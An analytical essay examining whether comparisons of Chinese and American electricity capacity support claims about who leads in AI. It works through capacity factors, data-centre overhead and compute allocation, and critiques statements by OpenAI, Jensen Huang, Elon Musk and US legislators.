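# Comparing Countries' Electricity and Computing Power in Arguments About the AI Race

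## The steps from power plants to AI models

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised computer chips, which need electricity. Companies train and operate the largest systems in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Politicians, executives and analysts therefore often predict which country will lead in AI by comparing how much electricity countries can generate or how much computing power they report. Most of these comparisons are between China, which has the larger power system, and the United States, which has the best-resourced AI developers. Some people call the difference between the two power systems the "electron gap".

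In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, arranged the AI industry in five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He called energy "the binding constraint", meaning that more of the other inputs changes nothing while energy is short. As engineering, the order of the layers is hard to dispute, since no chip runs without power. But ranking countries also requires some idea of how much of each country's electricity goes into making better models.

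### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which electricity is produced or used, and energy is the total over a period of time. *Measuring electricity*, a guide by the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. Convenient units for power plants and data centres are the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), a trillion watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW load running all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

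Large US power plants generated 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. Dividing by the 8.76 thousand hours in a year gives an average output of about 506 GW. The plants' installed capacity, the most power they can produce at one time, was about 1,281 GW at the end of that year. Their capacity factor, the ratio of actual output to the maximum possible output, was therefore roughly 40%.

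A 1 GW data centre would use 8.76 TWh a year if it drew full power every hour. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, puts the average draw of large sites at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, or 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year for a 1 GW site. If 1 GW is instead the size of the grid connection the owner requested, the energy is probably lower still. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, that data centres use around 50% of their grid connections on average, though they warn that this figure is poorly documented. At 50%, a 1 GW connection carries 4.4 TWh a year. Their central forecast for all US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, which works out at 74 GW of average draw but 148 GW of grid connections, and either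 number could be reported as the power that data centres need.

### Inside an AI data centre

Epoch AI treats a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. Most of that hardware is either graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel, or custom chips with the same purpose, such as Google's TPUs. The calculations are mainly multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

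The chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the equipment.

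Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre at peak load needs 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs draw. The estimate, based mostly on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, multiplies three ratios. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply the total by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment multiply it by another 1.4. GPUs therefore draw about 40% of the data centre's power, and a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs about 2,440 watts of supply.

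The ratio for cooling and losses (power usage effectiveness, or PUE) depends on the period it describes. Epoch AI's 1.4 applies at the peak, while Smith and colleagues modelled an annual average of 1.145 for US sites serving AI in 2024. Using 1.145 instead of 1.4 raises the GPUs' share to about half. Anyone converting a country's gigawatts into a number of chips has to choose between the peak ratio, which suits sizing a power supply, and the annual ratio, which suits estimating consumption.

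Even after accounting for overhead, data centers get different amounts of computing power from each gigawatt. Epoch AI lists two sites in the US that differ in this way. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW for computing equipment, and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has 824 MW. Abilene nevertheless has more computing power, about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance) against 818,000, which is 57% more per megawatt. Ranking the sites by electrical power therefore puts them in the wrong order for computing power. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, and Abilene uses Nvidia's.

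### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers divide their computing between training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well on vast amounts of data. Experiments include smaller trial runs, tests of new methods, the generation of artificial training data, and models that developers never release. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.

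The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed this spending. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of it at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably higher, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

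Inference also uses a large share of computing. OpenAI's computing in 2025 split roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs took a tenth of research spending, as they did in 2024, they used about a twentieth of the company's computing. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounted for about 35% of the power drawn by US AI servers in 2024 and that its share will fall to roughly 20% by 2030. Revenue from inference pays for the next model, but two countries with the same number of chips can still put very different amounts of computation into improving models.

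### The chain as a product

An inference from electricity to AI capability has to pass through installed capacity, electricity produced, electricity that can reach data centres, chips to use it, useful computation, computation given to frontier development, and finally the capability of the models. Up to the last step, the chain is a multiplication:

F = C × a × b × c × d × e

- C is installed capacity, in gigawatts.
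- a is the capacity factor, which turns capacity into average output.
- b is the share of that output that can reach AI data centres, because no one else needs it and power lines can carry it there.
- c is the share of the deliverable electricity that the country has chips to use.
- d is the useful computation obtained per unit of electricity, as a fraction of the best yield achieved anywhere. It depends on cooling and other overhead, the efficiency of the chips, and how much of the time they do useful work.
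- e is the share of useful computation that goes to frontier development, meaning training and experiments at the leading developers.

F is then the computation that goes into new frontier models, expressed as gigawatts running at the best yield. Converting F to FLOP requires multiplying by the hours in a year and by the best yield, but both are the same for every country, so they cancel in a comparison.

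Suppose that country A has eight times the installed capacity of country B. All the numbers here are invented.

| Step | A's share | A has left | B's share | B has left | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | | 800 GW | | 100 GW | 8 times |
| Electricity produced, on average | 40% | 320 GW | 50% | 50 GW | 6.4 times |
| Electricity that can reach AI data centres | 10% | 32 GW | 10% | 5 GW | 6.4 times |
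| Electricity that chips use | 12.5% | 4 GW | 80% | 4 GW | equal |
| Useful computation | 40% | 1.6 GW | 80% | 3.2 GW | half |
| Computation given to frontier development | 25% | 0.4 GW | 50% | 1.6 GW | a quarter |

Most of the reversal comes from the chips. If A also had enough chips to use 80% of its deliverable electricity, its final figure would be 1.6 times B's, despite its poorer yield and smaller frontier share. So the electricity argument can be sound, but only if countries can get the chips they want and struggle to power them.

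The shares also depend on each other, which multiplying them can hide. Strictly, c is the electricity that the country's chips can draw divided by the electricity that can reach them, capped at 1. If A doubles its power plants while its stock of chips stays the same, deliverable electricity rises from 32 to 64 GW, c falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, and the chips still draw 4 GW, so nothing further down the table changes. In a country where c is already 1, however, a new power plant connected to a data centre raises F.

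The evidence on the real shares is patchy, but it shows that they are well below 1. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows three months for installation and estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million was in operation. The five best-resourced developers, all American, probably used less than half of the world's operating total, including what they used to serve customers. The rest went to things like recommender systems, smaller developers and models for other fields. As for b, most of a country's electricity goes to factories, homes and offices, and AI's share of a large grid is still small. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power, which is about 6% of average US output. For China's larger system,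 Epoch AI puts the share at about 2.5%.

The last step, from F to capability, is not a fraction. Researchers have found that models improve predictably as training computation grows, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It also notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted attention in early 2025 for models trained with around 10% of the computation of similarly capable American ones. OpenAI used less computation in the final training run for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI thinks the total including experiments was probably higher.

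People disagree about how far a developer with little computing power can keep up by copying others. Epoch AI is sceptical because followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and because the leaders can copy them in return. Either way, a country with a quarter of its rival's F won't necessarily have models that are only a quarter as good, or even noticeably worse.

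Dividing A's product by B's shows that the ratio of the two countries' F equals the ratio of their installed capacities only when the ratios of all the other shares multiply to 1. So a statistic in this debate supports a conclusion about capability only if the steps between the two are similar in both countries or someone has measured them. Similar steps cancel in the division, and measured steps can be included in the multiplication.

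Even if each of the five shares is roughly similar in the two countries, their product may differ widely. If each share could differ by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the product could differ by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is nearly enough to cancel an eightfold lead. This is the worst case, in which every difference favors the same country; independent differences would partly offset each other. A comparison that starts at a later step requires estimating fewer shares. A count of AI chips in operation, for example, already accounts for power plants and grid connections, but inferring American leadership from it still requires estimating how much useful work the chips do, and for whom.

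## The argument that electricity will decide the AI race

Some of the best-known people in the AI industry argue that electricity will decide which country leads in AI, although a country's power plants are only indirectly linked to its AI models. Most of them made this argument between August 2025 and April 2026, using a few striking numbers about China. They drew different lessons from it. OpenAI wanted the US government to help it build data centres, while Nvidia wanted permission to sell chips in China.

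### OpenAI and the "electron gap"

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the argument in a policy paper, *Electrons Are Destiny*, in September 2025. The paper reported that China had added 429 GW of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to about a third of total US capacity. It called the difference the "Electron Gap" and added that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the US had none.

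On 27 October OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lehane (2025) compared China's 429 GW of new capacity with 51 GW for the US and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year, about twice the current pace. Other requests were closer to OpenAI's own business. Lehane wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres, and regulators to speed up grid connections and environmental permits. In *Electrons Are Destiny* the company had also asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and for priority access to turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put some industrial orders ahead of others.

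Lehane did not predict that China would win. He wrote that limits on generation "threaten" an advantage that the US still holds.

### Huang, Musk and Watt's Law

On 5 November 2025, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that US states were considering rules that could amount to 50 new regulations, while Beijing subsidised electricity for companies that ran Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). "Power is free," he said of China, a remark also quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China Will Win the Global AI Race*. He softened his prediction later the same day, saying in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

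A month later, Huang told an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the headline had left out his disclaimer. According to CSIS's transcript, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said China had twice as much energy as the US and put up buildings far faster, but the US was "generations ahead" on chips and perhaps six months ahead on frontier models. He also said China led on open-source models, which anyone can download.

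By April 2026 Huang was using China's electricity as an argument against US restrictions on chip exports. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an abundance of energy "makes up for chips", because a developer with nearly free power can run four or ten times as many older, less efficient chips. Patel objected that China would first have to make that many chips, mentioned estimates that it had about a tenth of American computing power, and added that the slower memory on its chips holds back training. Huang answered that the Chinese company Huawei had shipped millions of chips and knew how to link them together. He also said that plentiful chips can make up for scarce energy. This is hard to reconcile with his description of energy as "the binding constraint", because energy does not set the limit by itself if companies can make up for it with more chips.

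At Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the US, called electrical power the limiting factor for AI deployment. He predicted that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on, "except for China". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that China installs over 1,000 GW of solar panels a year. He divided this by four or five to estimate a steady output of about 250 GW, which he said was half of average US consumption.

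Musk was right to divide, but he started from the wrong number. China added 543 GW from all sources in 2025, according to official figures in *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a Bloomberg report on Energy Connects. Even if all of that had been solar, his method would give at most 136 GW, a little over a quarter of US consumption. He also said that China was building 100 GW of nuclear plants. In mid-2025 it was building 30 GW, according to US government data quoted by the trade publication Utility Dive in its report on Lehane's letter.

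In *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, Maryam Khan Cope, an associate at CSIS, proposed as a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per joule of energy. This in effect assumes that there are enough chips to use all the electricity that can reach data centres. The rule doesn't automatically favour the country with the most electricity, since a country can make up for having less power with more efficient systems. Cope counted systems engineering, software and cloud operations among America's strengths.

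Accounts that describe power as a solved problem in China come largely from two people whom Roytburg (2025) interviewed for Fortune in *AI experts return from China stunned*. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, had toured the country's AI hubs and found that people "treated energy availability as a given". David Fishman, a consultant on Chinese electricity, said that China's reserve margin (spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand) had never fallen below 80–100%, compared with about 15% for regional grids in the US. He said that China treats data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply", and could run idle coal plants if demand outgrew new renewables.

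### The premises

Together these statements make up an argument with four premises and a conclusion. Each raises a question that the slogan skips.

1. China has more electricity than the United States and adds capacity faster. How much electricity do the new plants actually produce?
2. Chinese AI developers can use that electricity. How much of it is spare, and how much can reach a data centre?
3. Electricity limits the growth of AI. Are chips or electricity the scarcer input, and in which country?
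4. The amount of computation a country has determines how capable its models are. How should anyone count that computation, who owns and uses the chips, how busy are they, and do national totals predict the gap between models?
5. So China will lead in AI. Would other indicators forecast this better?

The claim that electricity limits AI could be true of the US but not of China. Musk made an exception for China, and the delays that Lehane described are all American. If a lack of power holds back US developers while a lack of chips holds back Chinese ones, China's extra power plants do nothing for its models, and it doesn't follow that electricity will decide the race. The US would still build AI faster if it had more power, and OpenAI's requests depend only on that.

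Some analysts accept the argument's claims about electricity but reject its conclusion. The historian Chris Miller told a Senate subcommittee that America was at a "severe disadvantage" in electrical power and already could not make full use of its chips. But *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025) also credits the US with a commanding lead in computing power. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put energy first among the American gaps that policymakers should fix. But Chan (2026) wrote that if everything came down to computing power and a race to human-level AI, the US "would hold the decisive advantage".

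### What the speakers stood to gain

OpenAI needed a great deal of money and was asking for tax credits, loans and permits. In early November 2025 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the debt that AI companies take on to buy chips. She backed down after an outcry, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. According to *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025), some commentators thought a backstop might have merit if the US really was in a high-stakes race with China. OpenAI had asked for guarantees of chip purchases on those grounds two months earlier, in *Electrons Are Destiny*.

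Huang had put the Chinese market at $50 billion, and US rules kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of it. Nvidia also sells to American data centres, which can't install chips without power, so it stood to gain from both more US power plants and looser export rules. Musk said at Davos that SpaceX and Tesla were each working towards making 100 GW of solar equipment a year in the US, and that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years. CSIS discloses no direct sponsor for Cope's essay, and neither Ma nor Fishman was asking for anything comparable.

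These interests do not make the claims false. Companies that buy power by the gigawatt know how long they wait for it, and Nolan reports that Microsoft had chips "sitting in inventory" because it couldn't find enough power to use them. Samantha Gross, who studies energy at Brookings and has less at stake, also told Bloomberg that the availability of power, rather than the availability of chips, now determines the pace of US developers.

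Those making this argument reveal their interests more clearly in the remedies they propose. From the same premise about Chinese electricity, OpenAI concluded that the US should subsidise manufacturing and loosen permitting rules, Huang concluded that it should sell chips to China, and Musk concluded that it needed solar panels and satellites. Evidence that US data centres lack power does not help in choosing between these remedies.

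### How the numbers changed as people repeated them

OpenAI's papers used a figure of 12% in two different ways within two months. In *Electrons Are Destiny* it was the American share of global electricity growth in 2024, for which the company cited the International Energy Agency. Lehane wrote that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". Because this directly follows a sentence about China's share of global growth, it seems to mean 12% of everything the world added. But if 51 GW were 12% of the global total, the world would have added 425 GW, which is less than China added alone.

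The 51 GW is also 12% of China's 429 GW. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a summary the company published on the same day as the letter, correctly gives the American figure as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase". Utility Dive quoted the letter's version without comment. All the versions compare installed capacity, which counts a gigawatt of solar panels the same as a gigawatt of gas turbines.

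News coverage dropped Rui Ma's caveats faster. She told Fortune that she was not an energy expert and that her impression came from meetings and conversations with insiders. But in its headline, Fortune called her and Fishman "AI experts" and said that the race "may already be over", which neither of them said in the article. Tom's Hardware then based *AI experts warn that China is miles ahead of the US* on her post. One sentence of the Fortune article also restates Fishman's reserve margin of 80–100% as "at least twice the capacity it needs", although a margin of 80% is 1.8 times the capacity needed.

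People citing the generating capacity China added in 2025 emphasized different parts of it. Chan told the committee that China added over 540 GW, about 80% of it solar and wind. In May 2026 Representative Dave Min, a Democrat, confronted Interior Secretary Doug Burgum with 543 GW for China, 434 GW of it renewable, against 53 GW for the US, according to MEAWW's *Burgum Pushes Back After Senator Claims China Is Crushing U.S. Energy Growth* (2026), whose headline wrongly calls Min a senator. A month later Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, argued for "reliable baseload power". *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* cited only the 78 GW of new coal plants, about a seventh of the total. Min's figures suited an argument for renewables, while Babin's suited one for plants that run around the clock.

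### What the argument did in Washington

People in Washington were making this argument before OpenAI published its papers. At a House hearing in March 2025, Representative Bob Latta warned of China's ambitions in AI and concluded that "we need more energy and we need it fast", according to the law firm Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers* (2025). A month later, and five months before OpenAI published *Electrons Are Destiny*, David Turk of Columbia University told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the country was in "a global AI race" and had to bring on "new electrons" quickly (Turk 2025).

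The White House took up the argument that July in *America's AI Action Plan*, which said that American energy capacity had "stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out their grid". This overstates how long American capacity has stagnated. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* dates the slowing of the power industry's growth to the 1970s, but finds that electricity consumption was flat only from 2007. On the day the plan was released, President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and their power plants. He also promised that the US would build as much new capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, but on Min's figures it built about a tenth as much.

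OpenAI may have influenced some of this, but how much can't be determined from the public record. The company sent the White House recommendations in March 2025, as did many others. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts more than 10,000 responses and finds many of their proposals in the plan. Lehane's October letter allows the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", so the government could copy from it without naming OpenAI as the source. The letter cannot have caused the Department of Energy's steps towards standard rules for connecting large users to the grid, because the department had taken them the week before, and Lehane thanked it for them.

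Nvidia also had access to the government. *GTC DC 2025 AMA* (2025), from theCUBE Research, describes Huang bringing Energy Secretary Chris Wright on stage at the company's Washington conference, a week before Huang's remark about China. The appearance shows that they were in contact, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

Later witnesses in Congress took their figures on China from other sources. Miller told senators that China could have 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, citing a Business Insider article about a Goldman Sachs forecast. Chan cited Bloomberg for the claim that China had built the equivalent of the whole US grid in four years. By 2026, it had become standard to open a hearing by linking the AI race to the grid. Babin opened one that year on data centre permits by declaring that America must win the AI race with China, then described data centres as enormous consumers of electricity.

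### What Chinese officials do with it

In March 2026 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily presented the American warning as good news for China, describing the "electron gap" as a counterweight to US controls on chip exports. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) quoted Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University, who thought cheap power could offer a "critical workaround" to the controls. The article supported this with American sources, including a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centres pay about a third of the US price for electricity and a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 44 GW short of power by 2028.

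Chinese officials' statements also reach American readers. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, has said that "electricity is our competitive advantage". An article on Magzter quoted him alongside Goldman Sachs's 400 GW forecast, and the National Association of Manufacturers' *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far* reused a passage from that article containing the forecast. When a Chinese paper quotes American banks and American groups quote Chinese officials, the claim appears to have two independent sources, though it may have only one.

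Liu's agency also publishes figures for China's "intelligent" computing power, meaning the kind suited to AI. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the agency put it at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS, or 1,590 billion billion operations a second) at the end of 2025 and ranked it second in the world. How much the ranking means depends on how officials count. If it is accurate, it is hard to square with the electricity argument, because China uses more than twice as much electricity as the US, yet its own government claims only second place in AI computing.

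Huang cited the same ranking to Patel as evidence that China already had plenty of chips, calling it "the second largest computing market in the world". Beijing and Nvidia both benefit if Washington concludes that export controls have failed.

### Whether it is a race

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI is not a race because it has no finish line. He rejects the assumption behind the race story that the first country to build human-level AI gains a lasting advantage, because competitors copy software quickly and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk to two or three months, despite the export controls. Others estimate a larger gap. Huang said six months in December 2025,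 and Chan said "several months or more" in April 2026.

Graylin also points out that the loudest proponents of the race are AI labs and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. Lehane's letter closely fits this description, presenting faster permits under the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act as a way to keep up with China. Critics saw the same pattern in the White House plan, whose full title begins with "Winning the AI Race". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) treats deregulation as one of the plan's main aims. Graylin adds that people who use the usual excuse for avoiding regulation, that China won't slow down, ignore how heavily China regulates its own AI industry.

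But Graylin uses the electricity statistic too. He writes that China builds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and lists this among the foundations of using AI at scale. His argument is easier to defend than the one about frontier models, because widespread use requires a lot of computing in many places for years. Chan similarly argues that the contest has several dimensions, including adoption and integration into manufacturing, and that China is pursuing these more than the most capable model.

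People who think the US should hurry can concede much of this. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have "a narrow window" to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Miller told senators that large data centres in Virginia reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection. A wait that long is a problem for American developers however many power plants China builds, so the case for faster connections doesn't depend on the 429 GW figure. A crude comparison may still do some good by drawing politicians' attention to a real delay.

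Generating capacity does more harm as a target than as a way to compare countries. OpenAI asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year, using the same unit it used to compare the US with China. The US could meet that target with plants that produce little when data centres need power, or with plants that have no transmission lines to carry their electricity away. Lehane's own example of delay was a transmission line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete.

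## Installed capacity and the electricity it produces

OpenAI's 429 GW and the 543 GW that Dave Min quoted to the interior secretary are totals of installed capacity, also called nameplate capacity. Few plants run at their full rating for long. Solar panels produce nothing at night, wind turbines depend on the weather, and some gas turbines start only on the hottest afternoons. The capacity factor corrects for this:

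capacity factor = electricity produced ÷ (nameplate capacity × hours in the period)

Chinese statisticians publish utilisation hours instead of capacity factors. Utilisation hours are the electricity produced divided by the nameplate capacity. A 1 GW plant that produced 4.38 TWh in a year would have 4,380 utilisation hours, and dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity factor of 50%.

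### Capacity factors in the two countries

China Lianhe Credit Rating's *2026 Power Industry Analysis* (2026) lists the 2025 utilisation hours of Chinese plants, using data from the China Electricity Council, the industry association. For the US, EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* covers everything except coal and gas. North American Clean Energy quotes EIA's figures for those two.

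| Technology | China, hours in 2025 | China, capacity factor | US, capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1,088 | 12.4% | 24.0% |
| Wind | 1,979 | 22.6% | 33.8% |
| Hydropower | 3,367 | 38.4% | 34.4% |
| Thermal (coal and gas) | 4,147 | 47.3% | coal 48.7%, gas 58.4% |
| Nuclear | 7,809 | 89.1% | 91.1% |

In China a gigawatt of nuclear capacity produces about seven times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar, so adding the two capacities together gives little indication of output. American factors for converting capacity to output also don't apply to Chinese solar. At Davos, Musk divided his Chinese solar figure by four or five, which is about right for solar farms in the US, but the Chinese hours in the table give a divisor of eight.

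The Chinese figures are low partly because wind hours fell by 148 in 2025 and solar hours by 113, according to Lianhe, which attributes the drop to weaker wind and sunshine and to grids not accepting some of the electricity. The American solar figure leaves out rooftop panels, which have capacity factors of 10–25% according to North American Clean Energy. The two countries may also rate their solar plants differently, as discussed below.

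### What the 2025 additions can produce

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and about 93 GW of coal and gas, according to *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), an AFP report on the official data. That leaves about 16 GW for hydropower, nuclear and everything else.

The US added 53 GW of capacity, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Slightly later EIA data raise the total to about 55 GW. North American Clean Energy, citing those data, lists 27.7 GW of large-scale solar, 15.8 GW of batteries and 6.2 GW of wind. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, reports 5.2 GW of gas in *Despite Unprecedented Challenges, Clean Energy Is Still Growing in the US*.

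Multiplying each addition by its national capacity factor gives its expected average output over a full year. The calculation below treats China's last 16 GW as hydropower.

| Technology | China added (GW) | Average output (GW) | US added (GW) | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 39 | 27.7 | 6.7 |
| Wind | 119 | 27 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | 44 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Other generation | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
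| Batteries | not in the total | – | 15.8 | 0 |
| Total | 543 | 116 | 54.9 | 11.8 |

China's 543 GW of nameplate capacity has an expected output of 116 GW, about a fifth as much. The American total falls by almost exactly the same proportion, so the ratio between the countries is about ten to one by either measure.

This is a coincidence. Chinese solar and wind plants produce much less per gigawatt than American ones, which narrows the gap, but batteries make up more than a quarter of the American additions and generate nothing, which widens it. Without the batteries, China added about 14 times as much nameplate capacity as the US, and converting to output reduces the ratio to ten. EIA counts small-scale solar separately, while China includes its own in its 315 GW. Adding the 6.3 GW of small-scale solar that Americans installed lowers the ratio to about nine.

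Correcting for capacity factor therefore only slightly weakens the claim that China is adding far more generation, but it changes how much each type of plant appears to contribute. Solar made up 58% of China's new capacity but accounts for only a third of the expected output, while coal and gas made up 17% of the capacity and account for 38% of the output. The 78 GW of new coal plants that Brian Babin singled out would produce 37 GW on average, nearly as much as all 315 GW of new solar.

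The choice of technology matters as much for comparisons over time. The US record for new capacity is the 58 GW added in 2002, of which 57 GW was gas, according to EIA. At last year's capacity factor of 58.4%, those gas plants would have averaged 33 GW, nearly three times the expected output of the similar-sized additions of 2025.

The estimates assume that new plants will run as much as existing ones of the same kind. The Chinese hours for wind and solar, multiplied by the average of the capacity at the start and end of 2025, give 2,284 TWh, close to the 2,301 TWh that Lianhe reports. The assumption is weaker for coal. Thermal plants ran 232 fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024, and if wind and solar keep growing, new coal plants may spend much of their time on standby. If the 16 GW of other plants were all nuclear, the Chinese total would be 8 GW higher, but any pumped-storage plants among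 them would lower it, because they return electricity that other plants generated.

### How much of the new capacity shows up in output

Data for 2026 show what happens when a fleet grows mostly by adding plants with low capacity factors. At the end of October China had 4.16 TW of capacity, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to National Business Daily's *Installed capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts at the end of October* (2026). Over the first ten months the average plant ran for 2,406 hours, down 214 from 2,620 in the same months of 2025. Output equals capacity multiplied by hours, so its growth should be roughly:

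1.109 × (2,406 ÷ 2,620) ≈ 1.018

That is growth of 1.8%. *October power output of large producers down 2.1%* (National Business Daily, 2026) reported that the National Bureau of Statistics published the same figure for January to October, on output of 8,290 TWh. Anyone who used the growth in capacity to estimate the growth in electricity output would have overestimated it sixfold.

The same calculation for January to September gives 2.1%, using the figures in Li (2026), *National power statistics for January to September 2026*. Removing October from the bureau's totals leaves growth of about 2.2%.

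Multiplying capacity by operating hours does not reproduce China's reported output growth for 2025, however. Capacity grew by 16.1% that year and operating hours fell from 3,431 to 3,119, which implies that output rose 5.5%. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported a 2.2% rise in output. Total electricity consumption rose 5.0%, much closer to the estimate.

The three statistics in the formula cover different sets of plants. Capacity includes every plant connected to the grid, even panels on farmhouse roofs. The average of 3,119 hours covers only plants of 6 MW and above, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The bureau's output series covers only industrial enterprises "above the designated size", according to its English release *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 China consumed 8,944 TWh, up 3.7%,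 according to the National Energy Administration's *Electricity consumption up 3.7% in January to October 2026* (2026). This is 654 TWh more than the large producers generated. Small solar installations probably account for most of the difference, which helps to explain why consumption rose by 1.6% in October while the large producers' output fell by 2.1%.

The formula also uses capacity on the last day of the period, but output depends on the capacity in place throughout the period. China's capacity was growing by 16.1% a year at the end of 2025 and by 14.2% at the end of April 2026, before slowing to about 11% from June. The time-weighted average over the ten months is about 13%. With 13% instead of 10.9%, the formula gives output growth of 3.8%, almost the same as the rise in consumption.

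So the exact match with the bureau's 1.8% was partly luck, because the capacity figure was too low and the output series left out the small producers. The data still strongly support a less precise conclusion, that capacity grew by 11–13% and electricity output by 2–4%.

Part of the difference comes from the changing mix, since each new gigawatt of solar lowers the fleet's average output per gigawatt. The rest comes from existing plants running less. In October, large producers' wind output rose 33.7% and solar output rose 31.0%, while thermal output fell 7.3% and hydropower output fell 18.9%. A new plant that only lets an old one burn less coal helps the climate and lowers fuel bills, but it does not by itself give the country more electricity to use.

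China used about 494 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an average of 56 GW, or about half of what the year's new plants should be able to produce. Some of those plants opened too late to contribute much, including more than 40 GW of solar added in December. But even with all of them running in the first ten months of 2026, consumption was only about 44 GW higher on average than a year earlier. Whether data centres could use the rest of the new plants' potential output depends on peak demand, location and power lines.

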